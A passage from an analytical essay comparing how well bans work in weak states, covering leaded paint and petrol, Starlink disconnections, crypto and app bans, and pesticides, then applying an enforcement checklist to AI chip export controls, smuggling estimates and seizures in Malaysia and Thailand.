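Paint makers can also replace lead cheaply, but they far outnumber refineries. The charity LEEP tests paint in poorer countries and helps manufacturers change their recipes. In Malawi, brands using lead-based ingredients had 4 percent of the paint market in the latest tests, down from 89 percent in 2021, according to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026).

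Yet brands with 48 percent of Malawi's market still sold paint above the lead limit of 90 parts per million, up from 35 percent in 2024. Contamination at two large manufacturers put their paint about 10 to 100 parts per million over the limit, whereas paints in 2021 had been thousands of parts per million over. The amount of lead on sale has therefore fallen a great deal.

LEEP is measuring the results of its own work, and its *Malawi follow-up study results* (2023) revised the 2021 share of leaded paint brands from 89 percent to 67. The study attributed most of the early improvement to one brand with about 45 percent of the market, which appeared to have stopped using lead after LEEP approached it. Five smaller brands had not stopped. Even in paint, a charity could change much of the market by persuading one large firm.

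The same pattern appears across LEEP's programmes. In 20 countries, manufacturers with more than half of the leaded paint market say they are taking steps to remove lead. LEEP has struggled to get further because many of the remaining manufacturers are small and hard to reach. In Pakistan, 20 brands changed their recipes, but brands selling leaded household paint still had 41 percent of the market for oil-based paint in 2024, down from 88 percent in 2021. These programmes are much younger than the petrol campaign, so some of the gap may close.

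The Democratic Republic of the Congo has no accredited laboratory that can measure lead in paint, so LEEP shipped samples to the University of Wisconsin. LEEP's *New Research Drives Regulatory Action in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* reports that 46 of 84 household paints (55 percent) contained more than 90 parts per million of lead. Some were made locally and others abroad. The country adopted a binding limit in January 2026, after these tests, but its inspectors will still need a laboratory to enforce it.

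An established ban does not keep leaded paint out either. In August 2025 campaigners in the Philippines identified 27 paints from China and Thailand on sale, some of them online, that were over the legal lead limit, according to Pressenza's *Laboratory Tests Confirm Lead Content in 27 Imported Paints Sold Locally* (2025). The 27 were among paints the campaigners had bought to test, so they do not show how common leaded paint is in the Philippines.

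### Switching off Starlink

The American company SpaceX is the only operator of Starlink, its satellite internet service, and can disconnect any customer. A user needs a dish and a paid account. The dish connects directly to satellites, so a government cannot block the service through its usual network operators. Before many African governments had licensed Starlink, people in their countries used kits bought where it was legal, on roaming plans. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s Starlink Terminals Are Falling Into the Wrong Hands* (2024) found a widespread black market in kits, including in Yemen.

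Some governments seized the equipment. Namibia confiscated terminals and opened criminal cases against people who had them, according to WeeTracker's *Namibian Agents Are Confiscating Starlink Terminals In Hostile Crackdown*. Cameroon also seized kits, as Techpoint Africa's *Cameroon seizes Starlink kits ahead of service disconnection on April 30* reported. Officers had to find and remove the dishes one at a time.

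Starlink could act against every dish at once. Condia's *Starlink to discontinue roaming in unlicensed areas* reports that the company told customers roaming would end on 30 April 2024 in countries where it had no licence. Customers who had been away from an authorised location for more than two months would have to return or change the country on their account. The company could evidently tell where its dishes were. *Starlink has Faced Numerous Regulatory Obstacles in Africa* reports that it disconnected its service in Cameroon at the end of April after a government order.

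Zimbabwe had to wait longer. In January 2024 its authorities threatened to arrest people who sold or used Starlink, and in April its regulator ordered the company to disconnect them. The regulator was still threatening a nationwide police raid in July, when Starlink warned users that it would disable roaming, according to Broadcast Media Africa's *Zimbabwe* (2024). Zimbabwe then licensed the service, which launched in September, according to TeleGeography's *Starlink Expanding in Africa*. Terminals sold out within two months of the approval, which suggests that the ban had held back some demand, although the first shipments may have been small.

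South Africa shows how much discretion Starlink had. In February 2024 it switched off 350 to 400 accounts belonging to one unauthorised reseller, according to Techzim's *Starlink deactivates 350-400 accounts in South Africa* (2024). Other South Africans kept roaming long after the April 2024 deadline. Broadcast Media Africa's *Starlink Pulls Plug On South African Users Amid Regulatory Tensions* (2025) describes a new round of disconnections around the start of June 2025, 13 months after that deadline. Techpoint Africa put the number of people who lost access in the thousands. Starlink could locate its dishes, so it probably chose to delay.

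A very weak state can also benefit from Starlink's ability to disconnect customers. In April 2026 the Central African Republic announced the deactivation of roaming kits bought abroad (Space in Africa, *Central African Republic Suspends Unauthorised Starlink Roaming Kits*, 2026). The order did not apply to kits from locally approved sellers, so the government was trying to bring users under its rules rather than end all use.

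How much these cutoffs reduced total use is unclear. A disconnected dish stops working at its location, so a cutoff restricts its owner more than a block that people can get around with a VPN. But the South African disconnections of 2025 show that many users had stayed connected after the first deadline, and in Zimbabwe the cutoff lasted only until the service became legal.

Starlink did not comply with Iran's government, which had not licensed the service and complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The agency's Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran in 2023, but terminals in Iran kept working. The United States had eased its sanctions in 2022 to help companies provide Iranians with internet access, so Starlink's home government opposed a cutoff. Iran could still search for dishes or jam their signals, but it could not make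 the company switch them off.

### Why suppliers comply, and who gains power

Starlink had a commercial reason to satisfy African governments. It was operating in at least 20 African countries by October 2025 and wanted licences in more, and a reputation for ignoring regulators could have lost it those markets. In Iran it had no comparable business to protect. Innospec had little to gain by helping a country give up leaded petrol, because that country would stop buying the lead additive for good. It developed a lead-free alternative, but prosecutors argued that it promoted this only enough to avoid being left behind when lead sales ended.

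A willing supplier also has to know where its product ends up. Starlink can locate a dish after selling it, and Innospec knew which refineries it supplied. A company that sells through dealers may lose track of its goods, and makers of AI chips have this problem.

Pressure from buyers or the home government can change a supplier's risks. Refineries that refused to make unleaded petrol risked losing customers who could buy it on the world market. British and American prosecutors made bribery riskier for Innospec's managers, but neither government gave the company a reason to stop selling lead.

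When a state relies on foreign suppliers to enforce a ban, it gives up control over the timing and terms of enforcement. South Africa's refineries largely determined when drivers in Lesotho would switch to unleaded petrol, and Starlink decided how long South Africans could keep roaming. Starlink can also use its position to bargain. Some African governments reversed their bans on the service after the company contacted their top officials, though those governments may simply have wanted better internet access.

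Countries can regain some of that control by acting together as buyers. Wanjiku Manyara, who heads the Petroleum Institute of East Africa, told UNEP that the end of leaded petrol showed "Africa has the power to demand clean fuels from suppliers." East African importers could make that demand because other sellers offered unleaded petrol. A village that relies on Starlink for its only internet connection has much less leverage over its supplier.

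## What predicted success across the cases

The table compares sixteen bans, from leaded petrol to cryptocurrency mining. It includes bans in India and China, which are stronger states than most of the others, for contrast.

| Ban | Intermediaries (local assets?) | Can officials see use? | Gain from evading | Lawful substitute | Backers / opponents | Did the supplier help? | Outcome by yardstick |
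|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, sub-Saharan Africa | Few refineries and importers (yes) | Yes, with a fuel test | About 3 cents a litre | Unleaded petrol | UN agency, oil companies / additive maker | Refineries did, additive maker did not | Use: almost ended by 2006 |
| TikTok, India | Network operators, two app stores (yes) | Yes | Small for viewers | Instagram, YouTube | Government / creators | Yes | Use: creators lost most of their audience |
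| VKontakte, Ukraine | Internet providers (yes) | Not through a VPN | Small | Facebook | Government / users | No | Use: posting fell 60% |
| Starlink roaming, Cameroon and Zimbabwe | One company (no) | The company can | Large where other internet is poor | Slower internet | Regulators / users | Yes | Use: company disconnected dishes |
| Starlink, Iran | One company (no) | The company can | Large | Censored internet | Government / users, United States | No | Use: terminals kept working |
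| Cryptocurrency, Nigeria | Banks (yes) | Exchanges only | Access to dollars | Few | Central bank / traders | No | Use: very large market remained. Repeal: 34 months |
| Cryptocurrency, Bolivia | Banks (yes) | Barely | Large once dollars ran short | Few after 2023 | Central bank / traders | No | Use: nearly doubled in the month after repeal |
| Twitter, Nigeria | Mobile operators (yes) | Not through a VPN | Small | Other platforms | President / users | No, but it negotiated | Aim: company agreed to register. Repeal: 7 months |
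| Social apps, Bangladesh | Network operators (yes) | Not through a VPN | Free calls, online sales | Ordinary calls | Government / users | No | Repeal: 26 days |
| 26 platforms, Nepal | Internet providers (yes) | Not through a VPN | Contact, sales, news | A few registered apps | Government / young people | No | Repeal: 5 days |
| Illegal internet calls, Bangladesh | Mobile operators (yes) | Poorly | Thousands of dollars a month | Legal calls, later free apps | Treasury, gateway companies / callers | Operators did little | Use: two-thirds of calls evaded in 2009 |
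| Uber, Bangladesh | One app company | Poorly | A driver's income | Taxis | Transport authority / passengers | No | Repeal: licensing in 2018 |
| Motorcycle taxis, Lagos | None for informal riders | Yes | A rider's income | Too few buses | Residents / riders, passengers | App companies left, riders stayed | Use: riders back in one district by 2025 |
| Mining, Kosovo | Electricity company (yes) | Yes, where meters work | About €300 a month for a small miner | None | Government / northern miners | No | Use: some quit, police still seizing machines in 2023 |
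| Mining, Iran | Electricity company (yes) | Partly | Subsidised power | Licensed mining at a higher tariff | Electricity company / miners | No | Use: about 700,000 illegal machines in 2025 |
| Mining, China | Electricity companies (yes) | Yes | Cheap spare power | None | Cabinet / some local officials | No | Use: large fall, then a partial return |

No single column in the table separates the successful bans from the failed ones. Relying on firms with local assets doesn't, because most of the bans did so, including Nepal's, which lasted only five days. Detectability doesn't either, because officials could detect violations both in a petrol tank and on a Lagos expressway. Comparing bans that have something in common is more informative.

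### One country, several technologies

Nigeria's federal government relied on licensed banks and mobile operators to enforce its 2021 bans on cryptocurrency and Twitter. The firms obeyed, but many of their customers got around the bans. The government still won concessions from Twitter, which signed an agreement to end the ban on its service. It could not do the same with Bitcoin because no company could make concessions on Bitcoin's behalf.

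Informal motorcycle riders carried passengers without a firm as intermediary, and they kept returning despite years of seizures. But Lagos State ran that ban, so this case differs in its enforcer as well as its technology. App companies and informal riders in Lagos are a better comparison because both faced the same order and the same police in 2020. Only the companies, which had more assets to lose, stopped carrying passengers. The riders also had fewer alternatives, so assets may not explain the whole difference.

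In 2015, Bangladesh's mobile operators cut off Facebook and WhatsApp within hours, while their own SIM cards were still carrying illegal calls. The same operators were responsible for enforcing both bans, so their number can't explain the difference. They earned money from illegal calls but lost revenue to calling apps. The app block was also easier to check, since any official with a phone could see whether Facebook loaded. Both factors made the app block more likely to succeed, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

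Bangladesh replaced its ban on Uber with licensing, which reached the companies but not the motorcycle drivers who agreed fares at the roadside. Cryptocurrency use has risen there despite a ban, according to *Crypto adoption rises in Bangladesh despite restrictive stance* by the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group with an interest in that conclusion. The council cites press reports that agents of mobile banking services, who exchange phone balances for cash, are involved in the trading. The central bank can give orders to those services but has much less control over the shopkeepers who work as their agents.

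### One technology, several countries

Starlink offers the clearest comparison because the company and its equipment were the same everywhere. Iran's government could police its territory at least as well as Cameroon's and Zimbabwe's could, but only the two African governments got Starlink to disconnect users. Starlink had more reason to comply in Africa, where it had far more business to protect.

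In *Africa's cryptocurrency market*, Esu distinguishes outright bans on cryptocurrency from orders that only bar banks from handling it, and places Algeria, Egypt and Morocco in the stricter group. Three Moroccan authorities declared cryptocurrency dealings illegal in 2017. But by 2021 Morocco was one of the most active markets in North Africa, and in 2024 its central bank was drafting a law to regulate the trade. Egypt has required a licence since 2020 but has not issued any.

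India taxed crypto heavily instead of banning it. Axios' *India, China's regulation of crypto "weakly correlated" with participation* (2024) reports a 30 percent tax on profits and a 1 percent tax on most trades. Chainalysis still ranked India first for grassroots adoption in 2023. Regulators expelled several exchanges only at the end of that year, so the ranking reflects little of their effect.

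When China closed its cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, the yuan's share of recorded trading collapsed within days. A likely reason is that China had large domestic exchanges to close. If traders already use foreign platforms and pay each other directly, officials have nothing more to shut down, even under a harsher law.

*The comparative political economy of plastic bag bans in East Africa* (Behuria, 2019) is the most careful comparison of this kind. It is based on interviews with officials and factory owners in Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda. Rwanda banned thin plastic in 2005 and extended the ban in 2008. Inspectors made surprise visits, and smugglers faced up to six months in jail. Starting in 2005, Kenya announced four bans but enforced only the last, from August 2017, with fines of up to $40,000. In June 2018, Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni ordered manufacturers to stop making plastic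 bags, but he opposed the ban that November.

Rwanda had almost no plastics industry to object. One owner told Behuria that he had just borrowed money to restart his factory when the government announced its plans, and that he "almost packed up and left." But Kenya's manufacturers were more powerful than Uganda's, so industry power cannot explain why Kenya acted and Uganda did not. Behuria attributes Kenya's decision to local campaigners and to the UN's environment agency, which is based in Nairobi. Other explanations would also fit, because the comparison covers only three countries and involves at least three kinds of pressure.

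Smugglers still brought many plastic bags into Rwanda from its neighbours. Kenya's government put compliance with its ban at 80 percent after two years and 95 percent in 2021. The Conversation's *Kenya banned plastic bags 6 years ago* reports that small traders in Kibera, a poor part of Nairobi, were using the bags in 2019, and that traders could still get them six years after the ban.

### Other published evidence

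No statistical study seems to compare bans on different technologies across weak states. The available studies each cover one product, and their findings on how well bans work conflict.

Reviews of plastic bag bans are mostly discouraging. *Considerations, benefits and unintended consequences of banning plastic shopping bags* (Muposhi, Mpinganjira and Wait) attributes the bans' limited success to a lack of alternatives, weak enforcement, black markets and the power of the industry. Senegal passed a plastics law in 2020, but a study published by the King Baudouin Foundation found single-use plastic still everywhere.

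Bans on the most toxic pesticides, which several Asian governments introduced to prevent suicides, have done much better. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, reviewed nine studies published since 2017. Suicides involving pesticides fell in all nine, by between 28 and 92 percent. Total suicides also fell in four of the five studies that measured them. However, only one study had a low risk of bias throughout, and three did not account for trends that began before the ban.

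*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes a review of 23 studies across 15 countries. Deaths from pesticide poisoning fell in 19 of the studies, and bans reduced deaths more than licensing requirements did. Like leaded petrol, pesticides reach users through manufacturers and importers, and substitutes are usually available. Malaysia reversed a total ban on the weedkiller paraquat partly because plantations worried about finding a substitute. Poisonings then rose, according to *Surveillance of pesticide poisoning in an East and a West Malaysian hospital*.

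Statistical studies of cryptocurrency regulation give conflicting results. The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020) describes event studies, which look for unusual trading just after a government acts. These studies found almost no measurable effect on local trading from dozens of regulatory actions across six countries. *Global Bitcoin Markets and Local Regulations* used the same method on the six markets that made up 99 percent of world trading in early 2018. It found that regulation reduced local trading for some time, though less in countries with open financial markets.

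Dufouleur criticises this kind of research for treating the date a rule is announced as the date it starts, because governments often fail to enforce what they announce. The studies also cover the largest markets, most of which are in strong states.

*An Investigation into Bitcoin Trading* (Jangirala, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compared trading volumes in 45 countries and found that bans reduced trade more than other policies did. The Atlantic Council found only a weak link between restrictions and adoption. These findings appear to conflict but could both be right, because the Atlantic Council compared how much people use cryptocurrency, while Jangirala and colleagues looked at how much trade fell.

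### Ranking the predictors

A little arithmetic helps explain why an obedient intermediary is often not enough. Let *s* be the share of use that passes through intermediaries, *o* the share of that use handled by firms that obey, and *r* the share of cut-off use that moves to another route. Then

fall in use = *s* × *o* × (1 − *r*).

If 90 percent of use passes through banks, every bank obeys, and two-thirds of the lost use moves elsewhere, total use falls by only 30 percent. In Nigeria, most cryptocurrency use probably passed through banks and most banks probably obeyed, but much of the lost use probably moved elsewhere. Bangladesh's campaign against illegal calls suffered from low compliance among intermediaries. Almost none of the use of informal motorcycle taxis passed through an intermediary.

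The following order is a judgement based on the comparisons above. Sixteen bans are far too few to estimate a weight for each predictor.

1. A small gain from evading. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where ending a price gap revived legal phone traffic after raids had failed. Leaded paint is the strongest counterexample, because many brands kept selling it although replacing the lead is cheap.
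2. Intermediaries that handle most use and would lose more by disobeying than they earn from violations. The strongest counterexample is Nigeria's banks, which met both conditions and obeyed, but cryptocurrency trading continued without them.
3. A supplier that can cut off users and wants to. Starlink shows how much this can matter. Yet leaded petrol disappeared even though the main manufacturer of the lead additive bribed officials to keep buying it.
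4. A lawful substitute that people already know. Ukrainians had Facebook, while Nepalis lost most of their usual services in one week. Against this, some illegal phone calls survived in Bangladesh long after free calling apps arrived.
5. Strong backers and weak opponents. Indonesia's one-day ban on ride-hailing failed against an app that was already popular. Kenya eventually enforced its bag ban against a powerful industry, which is the best evidence against this predictor.
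6. Use that officials can see. Motorcycle taxis are the most visible activity in the table, and Lagos still could not remove them.

The gain from evading ranks first because it affects both *r* and *o*. A large gain draws users to other routes, and a share of it can be used to persuade an intermediary to ignore violations. This factor overlaps with the availability of substitutes, since a good lawful alternative reduces the gain from evading. The two are listed separately because a government can sometimes provide a substitute without changing any price, for example by running more buses.

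The number of intermediaries did not predict success by itself. Bangladesh had only a handful of mobile operators, yet two bans there had opposite results. Having few firms makes it easier to send orders and check compliance, but it does not give the firms a reason to obey. Ownership alone does not predict compliance either. Freyburg and Garbe describe how the Republic of Congo shut down the internet during its 2016 election although private investors owned all three providers. One of those investors came from a family with reported ties to the president's circle.

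### What state capacity adds

State capacity seems to add little to a ban's success when breaking the ban earns people little and most use of the technology passes through firms that will obey. The pesticide studies provide a rough test, because the governments differed greatly in capacity. Pesticide suicides fell by 34 to 39 percent after India banned the insecticide endosulfan. In Taiwan, which has a much stronger administration, pesticide suicides were 37 to 44 percent below the expected level after the government began banning paraquat. These similar figures tentatively suggest that a weaker state can get a large effect from this kind of ban, although the chemicals and the periods differed.

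Enforcement capacity matters more once users begin to move. A government that can trace peer-to-peer dealers, update a blocklist every day or inspect thousands of small sites can reduce *r*. Even so, China could not end peer-to-peer trading or keep miners from returning.

How a government uses its inspectors can matter as much as how many it has. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested this in Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September while the fish breed. Government agents visited randomly chosen markets to penalise sellers. The researchers varied how often agents visited and whether sellers could predict the visits, then sent undercover shoppers to try to buy the fish.

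Hake sales fell twice as much in markets with inspections as in those without. Some sellers hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed it was caught in August, when selling it was legal. Infrequent, unpredictable visits worked best. More frequent visits backfired because sellers learned the inspectors' routine faster and got better at hiding fish.

According to an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), a campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake was two-thirds as effective as the best inspection scheme, and the government chose to expand the campaign instead. The inspection scheme would be harder to copy for inspectors chasing motorcycles, because Chile is a fairly capable state and a market stall stays in one place.

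State capacity may also affect which bans governments attempt. If weak states avoid bans they know they can't enforce, the bans they do impose will be relatively easy to enforce, and capacity will look less important than it is. Lagos and Nigeria's central bank tried difficult bans, but nobody knows how many other governments considered similar bans and decided against them.

### Problems with the evidence

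These sixteen bans are included because journalists and researchers wrote about them, so they are not a random sample. A ban that quietly works gives people little to write about. If 60 of every 100 bans succeeded, but only a tenth of the successes and half of the failures received attention, a reader would find 6 successes and 20 failures and conclude that 23 percent of bans work. The pesticide bans suggest that this bias is real, since they get far less press coverage than bans on cryptocurrency or social media. Researchers may also be quicker to publish a study that finds a ban saved lives than one that finds no effect, which would bias the sample toward successes.

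The same ban can count as a success or a failure depending on the measure. Ukraine's ban on VKontakte looks like a failure when judged by how many people logged on, but a success when judged by how much they posted. Nigeria's Twitter ban was more effective for bargaining than for stopping people from tweeting. Figures from the government enforcing a ban are especially suspect, as with Kenya's reported 95 percent compliance rate.

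Some governments may also care more about announcing a ban than about its effect. Behuria suggests that the leaders of Rwanda and Kenya, whose international reputations had suffered, may have used environmental policy to look progressive. Counting mainly symbolic bans as enforcement failures would make weak states look less capable than they are. Excusing every failed ban as symbolic would also be wrong, because officials have an obvious reason to play down their aims afterwards.

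Because of these problems, the cases can't be used to estimate how often bans succeed, and the lower half of the ranking could easily change with a different set of cases. Comparisons within a single ban or a single firm are more reliable, because both sides received the same press coverage. The contrast between companies and riders in Lagos supports the view that firms with assets obey orders that individuals ignore. The conduct of Bangladesh's operators supports the view that firms enforce bans badly when they profit from violations. Pakistan's price cut supports ranking the gain from evasion first, at least for bans meant to protect a price.

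### A checklist for a new ban

The ranking was easy to fit to these bans because their results were already known. A fairer test is to answer these questions before a ban begins and then measure what happens.

1. Does nearly all use pass through firms that officials can list, and that have licences or property in the country? A foreign supplier counts if it can locate and disconnect users and has agreed to do so.
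2. Can officials check cheaply whether those firms are obeying?
3. Would the firms lose more by disobeying than they earn from violations?
4. Is there a lawful substitute that most users would find easier than the simplest way around the ban?
5. Is the money in evasion too small for anyone to build a business on it?

If every answer is yes, use should fall by at least half within a year and stay down for another year, but not otherwise. These thresholds are arbitrary, but they make it possible to refute the checklist. Anyone applying it should decide in advance how to measure use, so that they don't later pick whichever measure favors the checklist.

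Ukraine's ban passes on all five questions, and posting fell by 60 percent. By the checklist, Bolivia's ban should have had only a weak effect once dollars became scarce, but the jump in trading after repeal suggests that the ban had been holding back almost half of potential trading.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo adopted a limit on lead in paint in January 2026, which provides a new test of the checklist. The country has no laboratory to check paint, so the answer to the second question is no. Since 55 percent of the household paints in LEEP's earlier sample exceeded 90 parts per million, the checklist predicts that more than 27 percent of a similar sample will still exceed that level in early 2028. This prediction could well be wrong, because one large brand can change much of a market, as in Malawi.

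## Restricting AI chips and data centres

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI would limit compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run models and the data centres that house them. A state that joins an agreement to do this can inspect data centres on its own territory, but developers could still move chips to a state that has not joined, or that lacks the capacity to inspect, and train their models there. The host state needs little expertise, because developers can bring engineers or work over the internet.

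On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. More detailed proposals rely on knowing where the chips are. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a proposal called Plan A would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and let auditors check the logs. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. But auditors can only check chips they know about, so a hidden data centre in a country without inspectors would undermine either scheme.

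The American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, is the closest thing to a real test. China is a strong state, but many of the chips that reach it illegally pass through Southeast Asia, where governments have to help enforce another country's ban.

### The checklist applied to chips and data centres

| Question | AI chips | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|
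| Does nearly all use pass through firms that officials can list? | At the first sale, but not after resale | Yes, a site needs land, permits and power |
| Can officials check cheaply whether the firms obey? | No, servers look like other computer equipment | They can find the building but not easily see who uses it |
| Would the firms lose more by disobeying than they earn? | Chip makers might, front companies would not | Usually, if they depend on American chips |
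| Is there an easy lawful substitute? | Chinese chips, which are mostly worse | Rented chips in another country |
| Is the money in evasion small? | No | No |

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the restricted chips and can stop new supplies quickly. In early December 2026 it told its server suppliers and manufacturing partners to halt shipments immediately while it adapted to new export rules, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026). But a server full of Nvidia chips keeps working for whoever owns it, unlike a Starlink dish, which Starlink can disconnect years after selling it.

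Chinese developers want these chips badly. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the American think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025. Only two were trained on Chinese chips.

Data centres are much easier to find. They need cooling, technicians, fast connections and so much electricity that the methods used against cryptocurrency miners should work on them. If each H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 of them would need 140 megawatts day and night. Malawi's grid has only a few hundred megawatts of capacity, so the country could not host such a site without new power stations.

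Few low-income countries could power a large AI data centre, and for now the weak points are mostly richer places. In November 2026 the United States singled out five countries, none of them low-income, because of the risk that chips would leak from them: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A small consignment of chips could still pass through a poor country's airport, because transit doesn't require a data centre's electricity supply.

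### How many chips have reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the best estimate of how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch reached this figure by two methods. For diversion, meaning chips that leave lawful channels, it added up the quantities alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

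Two cases make up most of the reported smuggling in Epoch's estimate, one involving servers from the American company Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000). In a rough version of Epoch's calculation, three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest come to about 190,000. Epoch assumed that reports were about 80 percent accurate, which leaves 152,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch's central guess, the true figure is about 610,000. Epoch's own model gave 530,000.

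The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch allowed it to range from 10 to 80 percent. In the rough version of the calculation, a 10 percent rate gives 1.5 million and an 80 percent rate gives 190,000. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After adding chips that never passed through a dealer, it estimated a total of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

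The final estimate averages the two estimates, which also narrows the range. The narrower range is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent. That is doubtful, because some of the same deals appear in both and journalists supplied much of the evidence for each. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch's 169,000, but Epoch borrowed part of their method.

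C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit networks, looked for direct traces instead. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through other Asian countries to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These quantities are far smaller than Epoch's because C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it missed servers that smugglers had labelled as something else.

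### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham buyer in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors did not charge the company (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The accused allegedly filled warehouses with fake products to deceive American officials, according to CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*.

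The Southeast Asian buyer spent $2.5 billion on the servers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of them to China, over a few weeks in 2025, though Epoch notes that other passages suggest at least half of the total arrived there. A conviction would not establish the exact amount, and this case accounts for half of all the compute in Epoch's list.

### How much customs officers would have to seize

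Evidence conflicts on how much more smuggled chips cost. Grunewald and Fist found reports that they cost little more in China than lawful ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks, which would suggest that the ban barely restricted supply. But Epoch's list includes one deal in which servers worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $230 million, a premium of 28 percent. In another, about $50 million of chips sold for $103 million, a premium of about 106 percent.

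These deals also show how often customs officers would have to succeed. A smuggler who buys a shipment for *C*, sells it for *S* and loses everything if officers seize it will break even when the chance of seizure is

1 − *C*/*S*.

This comes to 22 percent for the cheaper deal and 51 percent for the more expensive one. Freight, bribes and the risk of prison would lower both figures. Even so, the business stays profitable if officers stop one shipment in twenty.

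### Malaysia

Malaysia became a transit point for chips while it was building one of the region's largest data centre industries. In February 2025 police in neighbouring Singapore arrested three men over servers that had gone on to Malaysia, according to Seer and Tseng in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*. Singapore's authorities valued the servers at $390 million. That July, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

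On 5 June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit ($13 million), in a consignment declared as computer components. The servers were being shipped between two Asian countries, which the customs department did not name, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). They were in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering Malaysia. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that the shipment lacked the necessary permits.

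In October officers at the same airport seized another 30 servers, worth $12.2 million. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), they linked the servers to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. If officials are right, the syndicate lost $13 million of equipment and tried again within months, which is consistent with it expecting most of its shipments to get through.

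If each server held eight chips, a common design, officers took 816 chips in the two seizures. Epoch's middle estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled by all routes in 2025. Even if only a tenth of that number passed through Malaysia in 2026, officers stopped about 3 percent, far below the break-even rate. The permit rule gives officers clear grounds to seize a shipment once they have opened it, but smugglers who lie on customs forms do not apply for permits.

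The rule also applies only to chips that leave the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose who uses them (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That half, 700 megawatts, could power 500,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The real number of AI chips is probably well below that, because many of these sites also run ordinary servers. Still, Chinese companies may have gained nearly as much compute by renting it in Malaysia as by smuggling chips from all countries combined. Epoch left rented compute out of its estimate because American rules generally allowed it at the time.

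Megaspeed's imports show how hard it is to tell smuggled chips from chips in storage. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia counted the chips at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have gone to China or been in storage, and under Epoch's model it was possible that none had been smuggled.

A year later the company was in the news. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation, since there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had asked for an inquiry. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the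 government announced a formal review on 19 November.

### Thailand, and the American response

Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the case, identified the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro indictment as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort. Its sources also said that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. No court has ruled on these claims.

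Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes Malaysia as the quickest in the region to act and Thailand as more exposed. A government may hesitate to investigate a firm that its AI programme depends on, much as Bangladesh's regulator was lenient with the state phone company Teletalk. But nobody has shown that Thai officials protected the firm.

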